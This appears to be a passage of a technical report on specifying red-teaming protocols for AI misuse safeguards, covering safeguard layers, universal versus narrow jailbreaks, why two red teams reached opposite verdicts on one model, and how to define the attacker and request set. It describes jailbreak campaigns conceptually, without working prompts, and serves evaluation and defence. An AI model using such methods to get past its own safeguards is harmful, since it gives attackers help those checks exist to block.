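# Specifying red-teaming protocols for AI misuse safeguards: access levels, effort budgets and pass-fail criteria

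## What misuse safeguards are and what red-teaming them is for

A misuse safeguard is a measure that keeps users from getting harmful help out of an AI system. Developers worry most about severe harms, such as help with a biological weapon or with breaking into computer networks. The users have ordinary access, through the same chat window or programming interface as everyone else. Developers test safeguards by paying or inviting a group of people, called a red team, to try to get past them and report how. Red teams sometimes use automated tools. A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked.

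The result of such a test can decide whether a company releases a model and to whom, so the test's design matters. If the red team is weak, has little time and works from a vague definition of success, it can pass a system that a patient amateur would break.

### The kinds of safeguard

Refusal training works on the model itself. The developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and trains the model to imitate those examples. People or another AI system then compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model towards the preferred ones. The main weakness is that this changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a survey by an industry body of AI developers.

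Classifiers are models separate from the main one. An input classifier scores each request before it reaches the main model, an output classifier scores the answer before it reaches the user, and either can stop the exchange. Classifiers add some delay and block some harmless requests, such as those from a vaccine researcher. These false positives limit how strict a developer can make the classifiers. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the safeguards conservatively and accepted that they would catch some harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

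Account bans should be paired with identity checks, because a ban does little to deter someone who can open a new account a minute later. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) pair them for that reason in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which sketches safeguards for an imaginary developer. The developer suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account. A human reviewer can report the worst cases to the authorities.

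The developer also repairs its safeguards when they fail. It learns of jailbreaks from its own classifiers, the internet, or a bounty programme that pays for reports, and adds them to the training data of the model and the classifiers. In the hypothetical example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer updates both every 24 hours.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, sorts safeguards into three groups in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards, such as refusal training and classifiers, stop people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. Access safeguards, such as identity checks and bans, keep attackers off the system. Maintenance safeguards, such as bounties and repairs, keep the other two groups effective over time. The Institute leaves out security against theft of the model, which is a different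 problem with different attackers.

Developers stack these measures because none of them is reliable alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, for example, lists model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring as its layers. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the case for stacking depends on the layers failing independently. In a hypothetical example, if two layers each miss one attack in ten and their misses are unrelated, one attack in a hundred gets through both. If both layers miss the same attacks, one in ten still gets through. A design diagram can't show which case applies, and finding out is a large part of what a red team is for.

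*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, finds that current evaluations largely focus on model-level safeguards and do not cover the whole stack, which also includes access controls and post-release monitoring. It also notes that the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms and access tiers, so one verdict per model is not enough.

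### Why safeguards came to carry weight

If a model cannot give an attacker much help, its safeguards hardly matter for preventing severe harm. The developer tests the model's abilities, finds them too weak to be of much use to an attacker, and argues that the model is safe even if someone jailbreaks it. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. It is one of the two kinds of safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe) in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

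The inability argument no longer holds once tests show that the model could give meaningful help. Developers set thresholds for this in advance, and they need a different argument for a model that crosses one. In DeepMind's scheme, this is the "red teamed" case, where the model has the capability and stress tests have to establish how hard it is to reach. Clymer and colleagues describe the aim as reducing the actual risk to that of a less capable model without safeguards. Developers can argue for release in other ways, such as by showing that society has become better at withstanding the harm, but to offer a dangerous model to the public they mostly have to argue that the safeguards hold.

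Four AI companies already say that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities and that they have responded with safeguards, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an online post that reviews company practice.

Anthropic's release of one underlying model under two names on 9 November 2026 is a clear example. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, which allow the company to offer it to all users, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations have to apply for access through a verification programme. On Fable 5.2, classifiers block exploit generation, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and most biology research tasks, and an older model answers instead, according to Help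 Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

The previous version shows more clearly how much depends on those classifiers. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon. It released Fable 5.1 to the public anyway because of its safeguards.

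A safeguard failure can lead to all users losing access to a model. Shortly after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, researchers found a way around the safeguards and the US government imposed export controls, according to *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei*, published by the Austrian outlet news.at. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month.

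Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early use, and that the company says its safeguards are just as robust. The classifiers could have become better at telling students from attackers, or they could just be less strict. Counting blocks can't show which explanation is right, so someone has to test the safeguards by trying to get past them.

### What a safeguard evaluation measures

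A capability evaluation tests what a model could do for an attacker without safeguards in the way, so testers turn the safeguards off or use a version that the developer has trained to answer everything. In one such benchmark, published with the November release, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for the company's Opus 5.5 with safeguards disabled. These figures indicate how useful the model would be to someone looking for security holes, but not how long a stranger would need to get the same work out of Fable.

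A safeguard evaluation measures how difficult it is to get past the safeguards. Its results have to be compared with those of the capability evaluation, since a jailbroken answer is only alarming if it is helpful. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unsafeguarded model's answer).

Either of these is easily confused with tests of the model's own conduct, such as whether it breaks out of a restricted test environment. Help Net Security reports that the UK Institute and the evaluation organisation METR tested the November release's underlying model before the release came out. Fable and Mythos share that model, so testing it does not by itself show that Fable's classifiers withstand attacks.

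Safeguard evaluations can use several kinds of evidence, and the cheapest is a fixed benchmark, in which the tester sends a set list of harmful prompts and counts refusals. Suppose the system refuses 998 of 1,000 prompts. This is good evidence of how it handles people who ask once, in those words, and then give up. But an attacker who gets a refusal changes something and tries again, perhaps for weeks, and the benchmark doesn't include those later attempts. Researchers call the benchmark's prompts static attacks, and they call attacks that change in response to the target adaptive attacks.

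Red-teamers are meant to adapt their attacks to the safeguards they face. The result is a record of what a given team achieved in a given amount of time, whereas a benchmark produces a percentage of refusals. For each red-teamer, Clymer and colleagues plot the number of harmful requests answered against the hours spent evading the safeguards.

Fixed benchmarks are still useful because they are quick and repeatable, show whether an update has broken something, and can measure false positives on harmless prompts. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends shared benchmarks so that outsiders can compare companies. But benchmarks alone cannot support a claim that the safeguards would stop someone who is trying to get around them.

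### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak works on a single harmful request or a small group of related ones, so the attacker has to start again for other requests. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

Sources differ on how many questions count as "most". Clymer and colleagues set a strict standard, defining a universal jailbreak as a procedure, either automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns any question into an input that produces the same answer as unrestricted access would. A method that worked on seven questions out of ten would fail that definition but might well meet a looser one, so "the red team found no universal jailbreak" means little unless the cut-off is stated.

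The distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks matters because severe harm usually takes many answers. Suppose an attacker needs 50 (all the numbers here are made up). If each answer takes a new narrow jailbreak and four hours of work, the total is 200 hours, though real narrow jailbreaks probably get quicker to find with practice. If a universal jailbreak takes 100 hours to find and then works immediately every time, the total is 100 hours, and a second attacker who copies it from a website needs almost no time. The first attacker saves a modest amount of time, so most of the danger comes from others copying the jailbreak.

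### The UK Institute's five steps

In February 2025 the Institute published a procedure for judging safeguards as a whole. The full document, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, came with a template that turns the procedure into concrete questions for developers to answer. The steps are these:

1. State the requirements. The developer turns a rule such as "users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model" into a requirement on the safeguards, namely that they prevent users from doing so. It is best to name the attackers and any assumptions here too.
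2. Plan the safeguards. The developer lists the system, access and maintenance safeguards it intends to use. It can withhold commercially sensitive details from some of the parties.
3. Document the evidence. This can include red-teaming of single safeguards or of all of them together, fixed datasets, and automated attacks. The Institute wants third parties either to gather the evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered.
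4. Plan regular reassessment, since new jailbreaks can undo safeguards that were good enough on the day of release.
5. Judge whether the evidence and the reassessment plan together suffice, and write down the justification. The AI Security Institute sees value in showing it to outside reviewers and publishing a version, with redactions if necessary.

A red-team protocol, the written plan for a campaign, mainly serves the third step, and also the fourth whenever the developer repeats the campaign. For the protocol to work, the first two steps must be specific, because a team cannot test a requirement that nobody has stated, or safeguards that will differ from the ones in the released product. The result is used in the fifth step, where the AI Security Institute has since acknowledged a gap. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the open problem as choosing what to measure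 and what threshold on that measure fits a given level of risk.

Setting the threshold after the test makes the verdict hard to check. Discussing a capability evaluation in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agreed with Anthropic that the new model had not reached the next biology threshold, but complained that it was unclear what higher number would have counted as reaching it. The same complaint would apply to a red-team campaign whose sponsors decide how bad the jailbreaks are only after seeing them.

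So the people who commission a campaign have to settle a number of things in writing before it starts:

- the claim under test, including the attacker it concerns, the version of the product, and the harmful requests the team will try to get answered;
- what the team may see and do, from an ordinary user's view up to the safeguards' internal signals;
- how many people work on it, with what skills, for how many hours, with how much money and what reward for success;
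- how complete and accurate an answer has to be, and how many requests a method has to unlock, before a jailbreak counts;
- whether monitoring, bans and repairs run during the campaign or get tests of their own;
- which results allow release and which block it, given how quickly the developer can detect and close a working jailbreak;
- what the team reports and to whom, and which changes to the model, the safeguards or the known attacks call for a new campaign.

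## Why two red teams can reach opposite verdicts on one model

At the end of June 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 prepared attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak. Earlier that year, experts at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had built a universal jailbreak for the same model in six hours.

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain, such as biology or cybersecurity. No attack met that threshold on GPT-5.5 in any of the five domains tested.

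The Institute's result appeared in a New York Times story that The Indian Express republished in May 2026. The Institute's red team had got hacking tips out of "OpenAI's newest ChatGPT chatbot" in about six hours. The story gives no version number, but the chatbot was almost certainly GPT-5.5, because OpenAI describes a matching test in that model's system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model). The Institute needed six hours in that test too, and the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied. It also worked when the model was acting as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Both accounts also mention a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert 20 hours.

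The Institute and FAR.AI also got opposite results on the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its tests, often within hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). FAR.AI tested Sol in the week of 13 July, just after OpenAI published that card, and again found none.

### How both results can be true

A red team that finds a jailbreak has shown that one exists, but a team that finds none has shown only that the attacks it tried did not work. The two results for Sol do not contradict each other, because the teams did not try the same things on the same system.

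| | UK AI Security Institute | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Several rounds up to the launch | The week of 13 July, after the launch |
| Access | Live feedback from the classifiers, the reasoning of a monitoring model, exact policy wording | The ordinary programming interface |
| Attacks | Developed against Sol itself, often within hours | 1,500 combinations, fixed in advance |
| Tasks | Included long agentic tasks | One message, sometimes with scripted follow-ups |
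| Result | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round | No universal jailbreak in five domains |

The type of attack and the Institute's inside view of the safeguards seem to explain the opposite verdicts better than OpenAI's repairs do. OpenAI worked to close the specific jailbreaks that the Institute reported, so those might no longer have worked when FAR.AI tested the system in July. But the repairs probably don't explain why FAR.AI found no new ones. OpenAI had also improved the system between the Institute's rounds, and the Institute got through again each time. The Institute told OpenAI that it expected further red-teaming to turn up similar jailbreaks. The published results can't separate the effect of the attack type from that of the inside view, because the Institute's testers had both.

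FAR.AI's definition of "universal" doesn't explain the contrast either. The Institute's jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on 100% of the cyber queries it was tested on, which would meet FAR.AI's 75% cut-off, although the two teams used different queries.

### The target changes

OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the Institute reported its jailbreak. The Institute could not verify the final configuration because the version OpenAI provided contained a configuration error. FAR.AI tested the public product some weeks later. The two teams therefore tested different versions of the safeguards, and the Institute was never able to check the version FAR.AI tested.

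OpenAI measured how much such changes matter by testing the same model and jailbreak under three safeguard setups. It used the best universal jailbreak from its own automated search on Sol and tested it on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. The jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks with blocking switched off, 10.0% with the safeguards that were in place during OpenAI's first internal campaign, and none after further repairs.

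Claude Fable 5 went through a similar change in public. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the model returned from its June suspension on 1 July, and that the cybersecurity jailbreak that led to the suspension had been addressed. Two weeks later, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in it. Whether or not the June jailbreak was universal, the two findings apply to different safeguards under one product name.

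An update may not make a model safer in every domain. Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3, using attacks an expert had assembled. On Grok 4.5, the same attacks produced none for biology but at least as many as before in each of the other four domains. A team that tested only biology would report that the safeguards had improved.

### One model name covers several products

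A statement that "GPT-5.6 passed" is ambiguous because the GPT-5.6 models and their safeguards differ. GPT-5.6 Sol has safeguards that screen conversations and block some answers. OpenAI also built GPT-5.6-Cyber on top of Sol and trained it to refuse less in authorised security work, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. Verified security researchers can also get looser restrictions on the main models. Sol and the mid-sized Terra have classifiers that read the model's internal signals while it writes, but Luna, the smallest model in the family, does not.

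Safeguards can also vary by account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes stricter refusals for accounts the company considers higher-risk, and OpenAI may move an account to a more restrictive setting after suspicious use. Because a red team constantly sends suspicious requests, it could start by testing the ordinary safeguards and end up testing stricter ones without noticing. A team that keeps opening new accounts would have an easier time, and so would an attacker who did the same.

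Ordinary interface settings, such as reasoning level, can also affect the result. Timm and colleagues note that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer. They ran Grok and Gemini at the highest available reasoning level, GPT-5.5 at the second highest, and Sol at medium in the first stage, with a plan to retest any promising attack at high. The lower setting should have made Sol easier to break, which makes FAR.AI's result for Sol slightly stronger. But a second team that didn't record its reasoning level could get a different number just because the level was different.

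### Red-teamers differ, and they learn

FAR.AI's test measured skill directly. A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random from 67 known techniques, and then one experienced red-teamer chose 500 combinations of the same techniques.

| Model | Random combinations that were universal | Expert's combinations that were universal |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
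| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |

The same techniques were 12 times as productive per attempt on Grok, and about 26 times on Gemini, when an expert used them. One person chose all 500, so another expert might have scored quite differently.

However, skill hardly changed which weak points the attacks exposed. Across the ten pairings of Grok or Gemini with a domain, the safeguards ranked in nearly the same order under random and expert attacks (rank correlation 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match). Comparisons between models may therefore vary less from one red team to another than absolute counts do.

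Red-teamers also get better with practice. OpenAI has worked with some of its outside testers over many launches, and it describes them as building up knowledge of its policies, models and safeguards. This makes them better at finding holes, but it also means that the same team's results from January and July are not directly comparable. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives an example in which, for some kinds of request, the later of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. If the experts became more skilled in the meantime, the safeguards improved by more than that figure suggests.

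### Fixed attacks run out of steam on strong safeguards

Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them across every combination and every request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that fixed attacks tend to stall against the most robust targets, and that adaptive ones can do particularly well there. In their table of results, fixed attacks were enough to show that the safeguards on Grok and Gemini were weak. Fixed attacks found nothing on Sol and Fable, but they are also the least informative kind of attack on those two models.

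In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI calls its test "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Failing it means a model has a problem that other developers have already solved, but a model that passes might still be broken by a patient expert, as Sol was in the Institute's tests.

### Chance and grading

A model can answer the same request differently each time. In the Institute's capability test of GPT-5.5, the model completed the 32-step network attack in one attempt out of ten, so a tester who tried once would most likely have concluded that it couldn't.

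Chance affects safeguard tests most when a result lies near the cut-off. FAR.AI's final stage used 72 requests per domain and required a jailbreak to succeed on at least 54. Suppose a jailbreak has a 75% chance of working on each request, independently of the others. It would pass about half the time, so two identical runs would disagree about half the time. With an 85% chance per request, it would pass in about 99% of runs.

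Someone also has to decide whether each answer counts as a jailbreak. FAR.AI used three automated graders and checked them against human labels on 600 answers. People who labelled the same answer mostly agreed (0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The automated graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks.

That miss rate could change a verdict. If a method actually works on 90% of requests and, to simplify, the graders miss answers at the same rate throughout, they would score it at about 69%, and it would no longer count as universal. Timm and colleagues argue that the errors don't affect the comparison between models, which is reasonable when one model has hundreds of universal jailbreaks and another has none. The misses are also unlikely to explain the result for GPT-5.5, since attacks on it rarely succeeded in preliminary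 runs. But for a model near the cut-off, the grader's strictness could decide the outcome.

People also disagree about which requests are harmful and what makes a jailbreak "universal". FAR.AI had two experts rate each of its more technical requests, and in chemistry and explosives they only partly agreed on which ones were clearly harmful. The four private companies that tested GPT-5.6 for OpenAI had to get prohibited answers on "multiple examples", and OpenAI then tried the attack on longer tasks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads the Institute's red team, describes universal jailbreaks as ones that let users carry out harmful processes needing many interactions with the model. A method could work on 54 separate questions and still fail halfway through a long project.

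### Secret attacks and incomplete reports

Red-teaming experiments are harder for a sceptic to repeat than those in most sciences, because the most important part of the method is a working recipe for misuse. FAR.AI removed details of its successful attacks from the public report and offers the full version to governments, developers and established security researchers on request. The Institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies.

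Even if a red team published its jailbreak, outsiders could verify it only briefly, because developers patch attacks that circulate widely. A sceptic who tried the jailbreak a month later and failed would learn only that someone had fixed it. OpenAI, by contrast, reproduces the jailbreaks it receives, repairs the safeguards and later reruns the old attacks to check that the repairs still hold. It can therefore repeat an attack that outsiders have to take on trust.

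Testers can keep their attacks secret and still publish how they set up a test, but accounts published in 2026 vary widely in how much of the setup they disclose. FAR.AI gives the dates, model settings, number of attacks and requests, cut-offs and grading errors. OpenAI's account of the Institute's GPT-5.5 test gives the hours and the outcome, but not the number of testers, the number of queries or the testers' view of the safeguards. Its account of the GPT-5.6 test describes the testers' view in detail, but gives the effort only as "often" within hours and the number of rounds only as "several". A second team could set up something close to FAR.AI's test from the public report, but could not do the same for either of the Institute's tests.

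### What reproducibility can mean

For a release decision, it is enough that a second team following the same protocol reaches the same decision. It doesn't have to find the same jailbreak, because there are many ways through a set of safeguards and two good teams might well find different ones. Both teams can meet this standard while keeping their attacks secret.

Two equally good teams can reach opposite verdicts on the same system by chance, even when they follow the same rules and neither makes a mistake. Suppose each team has a 70% chance of finding a universal jailbreak within its budget, and that they work independently. Both find one 49% of the time, and both miss 9% of the time. In the remaining 42% of cases, one team finds a jailbreak and the other doesn't, so their verdicts differ.

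The sponsor can reduce this disagreement by choosing a budget at which teams would nearly always succeed or nearly always fail, or by pooling several teams under one rule. If either team's success counts as a failure of the safeguards, the pair in the example finds a jailbreak 91% of the time. Two such pairs would agree with each other about 84% of the time, compared with 58% for two single teams. Pooling also makes the test stricter, since two teams with 100 hours each spend 200 hours between them, and the pass mark has to account for that.

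Even a reproducible yes-or-no verdict can be uninformative. The Institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Indian Express. An equally skilled team would probably confirm those findings, but they still wouldn't show which model was safer. The number of hours needed to find the gaps is more informative.

### Making a campaign checkable

To give red teams a frozen version, the developer keeps the model, the classifiers, their thresholds, the account type and the reasoning level unchanged until the campaign ends. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI partly met this standard by giving its private testers a special interface that mirrored the product. But it also kept improving the safeguards as findings came in over more than a month. This is a sensible way to repair holes, but it means the campaign did not test the same version throughout. It would be better to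 find and repair holes first, then freeze the result and test it afresh.

A quick check before the timed test begins can catch configuration errors like the one in the GPT-5.5 test. The team sends a few requests that the safeguards should block and a few that they should allow. If the answers are wrong, the developer has supplied the wrong system.

Two independent teams receive the same frozen version, requests, access and budget, and they don't talk to each other until both have reported. Having many testers doesn't replace these conditions. Four private companies and the Institute all tested GPT-5.6, but not all under the same terms, and OpenAI changed the target during testing. Their results helped improve the safeguards, but they can't show how often two teams would agree.

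If both teams find jailbreaks, the overlap gives a rough idea of how many remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Say one team finds 10 distinct jailbreaks, the other finds 8, and 4 are the same. The second team has found 4 of the first team's 10, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the jailbreaks, there are about 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20 in total. The teams have found 14 of them, so about 6 remain. The real number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones first, which inflates the overlap.

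Two teams can also agree that a model is safe because neither is skilled enough to find its weaknesses. To check for this, someone outside both teams can reintroduce a known weakness in the test copy, never in the public product, without telling the red-teamers where it is. If they miss it, their failure to find anything else is little evidence that the model is safe. The developer could choose a jailbreak from its archive of repaired ones and undo the repair. Preferably, a different team would have found that jailbreak in a known number of hours, so that the difficulty is realistic and the testers don't recognise their own work.

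FAR.AI's results include something close to this check. The same attacks that found nothing on Sol produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on Grok and Gemini, so the tools and graders clearly worked. But those models had weaker safeguards, and success there is little evidence of the ability to find a subtle flaw in strong ones. OpenAI's tests of its models as research assistants are a closer parallel. In six of the tasks, a model has to rediscover bad behaviour or faulty training set-ups that OpenAI's researchers had already found, without a hint about what to look for. The searcher there is a model and the faults aren't jailbreaks, but the tasks likewise test how good a search is by running it where the answer is known.

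A single planted weakness is a poor test of a red team. A team with a 50% chance of finding it has only about a 3% chance of finding all of five similar ones, if each find is independent. The planted weaknesses also have to resemble the ones the sponsor worries about. Finding five gaps in a text classifier does not show that a team could defeat the safeguards during a long agentic task.

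## Stating the claim to be tested: the attacker, the deployment and the harmful requests

Two red teams can agree on a verdict only if they test the same claim, and a usage policy is too vague to be that claim. For example, a policy might say "users may not build weapons". Following the UK AI Security Institute's first step, the developer rewrites this rule as a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from building weapons with the model. A red team still can't test that requirement, because "users" could mean a teenager or a government laboratory, "weapons" could mean a pipe bomb or an engineered virus, and the developer may sell the model through several channels with different safeguards.

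The risk categories in company policies are broad too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by making it much easier for newcomers to start or by increasing the damage an operation can do. A single test is unlikely to cover both newcomers, who need help with almost everything, and experienced hackers, who might only want one difficult piece of code.

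### From a policy to a claim

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues starts from the claim that an AI assistant with its safeguards in place causes, on average, no more than a set amount of large-scale harm. This average takes into account how many people try to cause harm and how likely each is to succeed. The developer picks the unit of harm, such as deaths per year or financial damage, and later uses an "uplift model" to convert the red team's results into that unit.

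The developer of an imaginary model X might write:

> From 1 to 31 March, with the safeguards on X's public API in place, the expected harm from lone novices who try to make a known pathogen with X's help will be below the company's threshold.

This version specifies the harm, the threat actor (the kind of attacker the safeguards must stop), the deployment and the period. It leaves out skilled groups, explosives, the chat app and April, and the developer has to justify each omission. The safety case does this with a separate claim that the assistant can't push risk above the threshold except by helping novices along the chosen path. That claim is based on expert judgement about the results of capability evaluations, which a red team doesn't check. If the experts are wrong, the model could still be dangerous even if the safeguards pass an honest test.

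Clymer and colleagues have the developer estimate the risk a month ahead and commit to correcting the deployment within a month if the estimate rises towards the threshold. They call the one-month period arbitrary. A sensible length depends partly on how fast the safeguards change.

Safeguards can change a lot in a few months, according to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which describes a benchmark of biology prompts. In the three months it took to finish the benchmark, refusals of dangerous prompts by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30% because Google had added refusals to its API. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 began to refuse less, and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed.

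### The attacker

Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 available. They count it as a misuse attempt when a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm along the chosen path.

The red team should be able to buy what the attacker could buy with $30,000. The two-week figure lets the developer ignore people who give up sooner, on the assumption that nobody can cause this particular harm faster. That assumption is plausible for growing a pathogen but much less so for many cyberattacks. Two weeks is only a minimum, and some attempts would go on for months.

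The definition of a novice limits experience in the field relevant to the harm, but not skill at jailbreaking. A programmer who jailbreaks chatbots as a hobby but has no laboratory experience is a novice in biology. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the developer to hire contractors with a record of evading safeguards, so that the red team is at least as good at jailbreaking as the novices it represents.

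Companies use the word "novice" differently. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical risk refers to anyone with a basic relevant technical background, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Someone with that background could skip many of the basic questions a complete beginner would need to ask. Two companies could therefore test their safeguards against quite different people and both report that the safeguards stop novices.

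The claim changes more when the attacker is a skilled group or a state. In the table below, the figures for the novice's money and time come from Clymer and colleagues, and the other entries are illustrative.

| | Lone novice | Skilled group | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Under $30,000 | $1 million | No useful limit |
| Time | Over two weeks | A year | Several years |
| Help needed | Most steps | A few hard steps | Speed, or help with something new |
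| Requests | Many, from basic to advanced | Few and specialised | Few, close to current research |
| Other sources of help | Search engines, weaker models | Trained members, paid advisers | Its own scientists and models |

A skilled group needs fewer answers to cause harm, so the safeguards must let fewer through. Its members can also work in parallel, so five people working eight hours each can spend 40 hours on the safeguards in one day, which would take a lone attacker a working week. Their specialised questions may also look more like ordinary research.

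Leaving skilled attackers out of the claim can be a serious omission. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the underlying model had reached the company's threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons but not the one for novel weapons. It called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A test against novices would not show whether Fable's safeguards stop those attackers. The same question arises for the less capable Sonnet 5. Anthropic thought the model gives limited help to people who lack the ability to develop such weapons, but it was uncertain how much the model might speed up people who already have expertise.

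An ordinary red team probably can't test a claim that safeguards stop a state. The team would need at least the attacker's resources, and no group of contractors can match a government's. A state may also have ways to avoid the safeguards, such as stealing the model. A developer could test a more modest claim, such as how many weeks of work the safeguards add for a team of ten specialists. Otherwise, it should say openly that the claim doesn't cover states.

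### Each deployment needs its own verdict

A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built from it, with an interface, safety filters and other parts. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, draws this distinction and notes that one model can be used in many systems with different risks. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) similarly separates tests of a model, a configured system, a set of safeguards and the effect of AI access on human performance, because these tests can support different conclusions.

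*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, the GovAI report, recommends that companies report whether safeguards are adequate for each major deployment configuration. The configurations could differ in these ways:

- In a consumer app, the developer writes the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and attackers mostly type by hand.
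- Through a programming interface (API), the customer writes those instructions, connects tools and can send thousands of requests automatically.
- When a cloud company resells the model, that company may run the identity checks and bans. The developer may see less of the traffic, so it could have more trouble spotting a repeat offender.
- In a trusted-access tier, the developer relaxes some safeguards for users it has vetted. The likely attacker is someone who lied to get in or took over a vetted user's account, so the vetting needs a test as well.

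Attackers can choose which combination of model, channel and tier to attack, so averaging results across combinations would be misleading. Suppose a red team needs 200 hours to get past the safeguards in the app and 30 hours through a cloud reseller. An attacker who can open a cloud account faces 30 hours of work, however good the app's safeguards are. But testing every combination is expensive. A developer could run the full campaign on the weakest configuration and only spot-check the others, provided it can show that they have all the same safeguards plus additional ones.

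GovAI's report recommends trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers as models become more scientifically capable, with extra oversight wherever the developer relaxes restrictions on the model itself. The same answer can therefore be a failure in one deployment and correct in another. SecureBio's benchmark includes 149 prompts about biomedical research that someone could misuse. Models should refuse these prompts from the general public but answer them for verified researchers, so getting an answer through a trusted-access account isn't a jailbreak.

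The report also calls for companies to specify how safeguard requirements rise as a model gives more biological help within the same capability tier, and how they reassess the safeguards when new findings emerge. A new model in the same tier as its predecessor may still be more useful to an attacker, so the developer shouldn't simply reuse the old claim.

The version tested has to match the deployment the claim is about. SecureBio tests pre-release versions that are as close as possible to the deployment configuration, including the tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also asks for versions without safety filters, to see what an attacker would gain if the safeguards failed.

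### Building the request set

The request set is the fixed list of harmful requests that the red team tries to get answered. Experts on the threat write the requests, each of which specifies information to obtain. Red-teamers may rephrase a request or divide it into parts, because a real attacker would do the same.

Since nobody can list every route to a harm, Clymer and colleagues suggest using a subset of harmful requests that covers each stage of the path, with each stage represented in proportion to how often a malicious user would ask about it. Those proportions can come from expert estimates or from studies of people attempting comparable tasks with AI help.

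Coverage of each stage matters because a single overall score can hide which stages a jailbreak unlocks, while results by stage show them. Suppose the path has six stages and the set has 12 requests for each, or 72 in total. A jailbreak that works on every stage but one unlocks 60 requests, or 83%. It would count as universal under FAR.AI's 75% cut-off, although an attacker who needs help with all six stages could not complete the path. A jailbreak that works on only one stage unlocks 17% and looks narrow, but that stage might be the only one a skilled group needs help with.

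The number of requests needed depends on the attacker. In the hypothetical example by Clymer and colleagues, experts judge that a novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day. That is at most 42 useful answers in two weeks, or about 270 in three months. If testing continues after release, the red team will eventually ask for information it already has, so the developer needs to keep some requests in reserve.

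The people who build the safeguards shouldn't see the test requests or the specific process that produced them. Otherwise they could, even unintentionally, build safeguards that block those requests and little else.

#### Safe stand-ins

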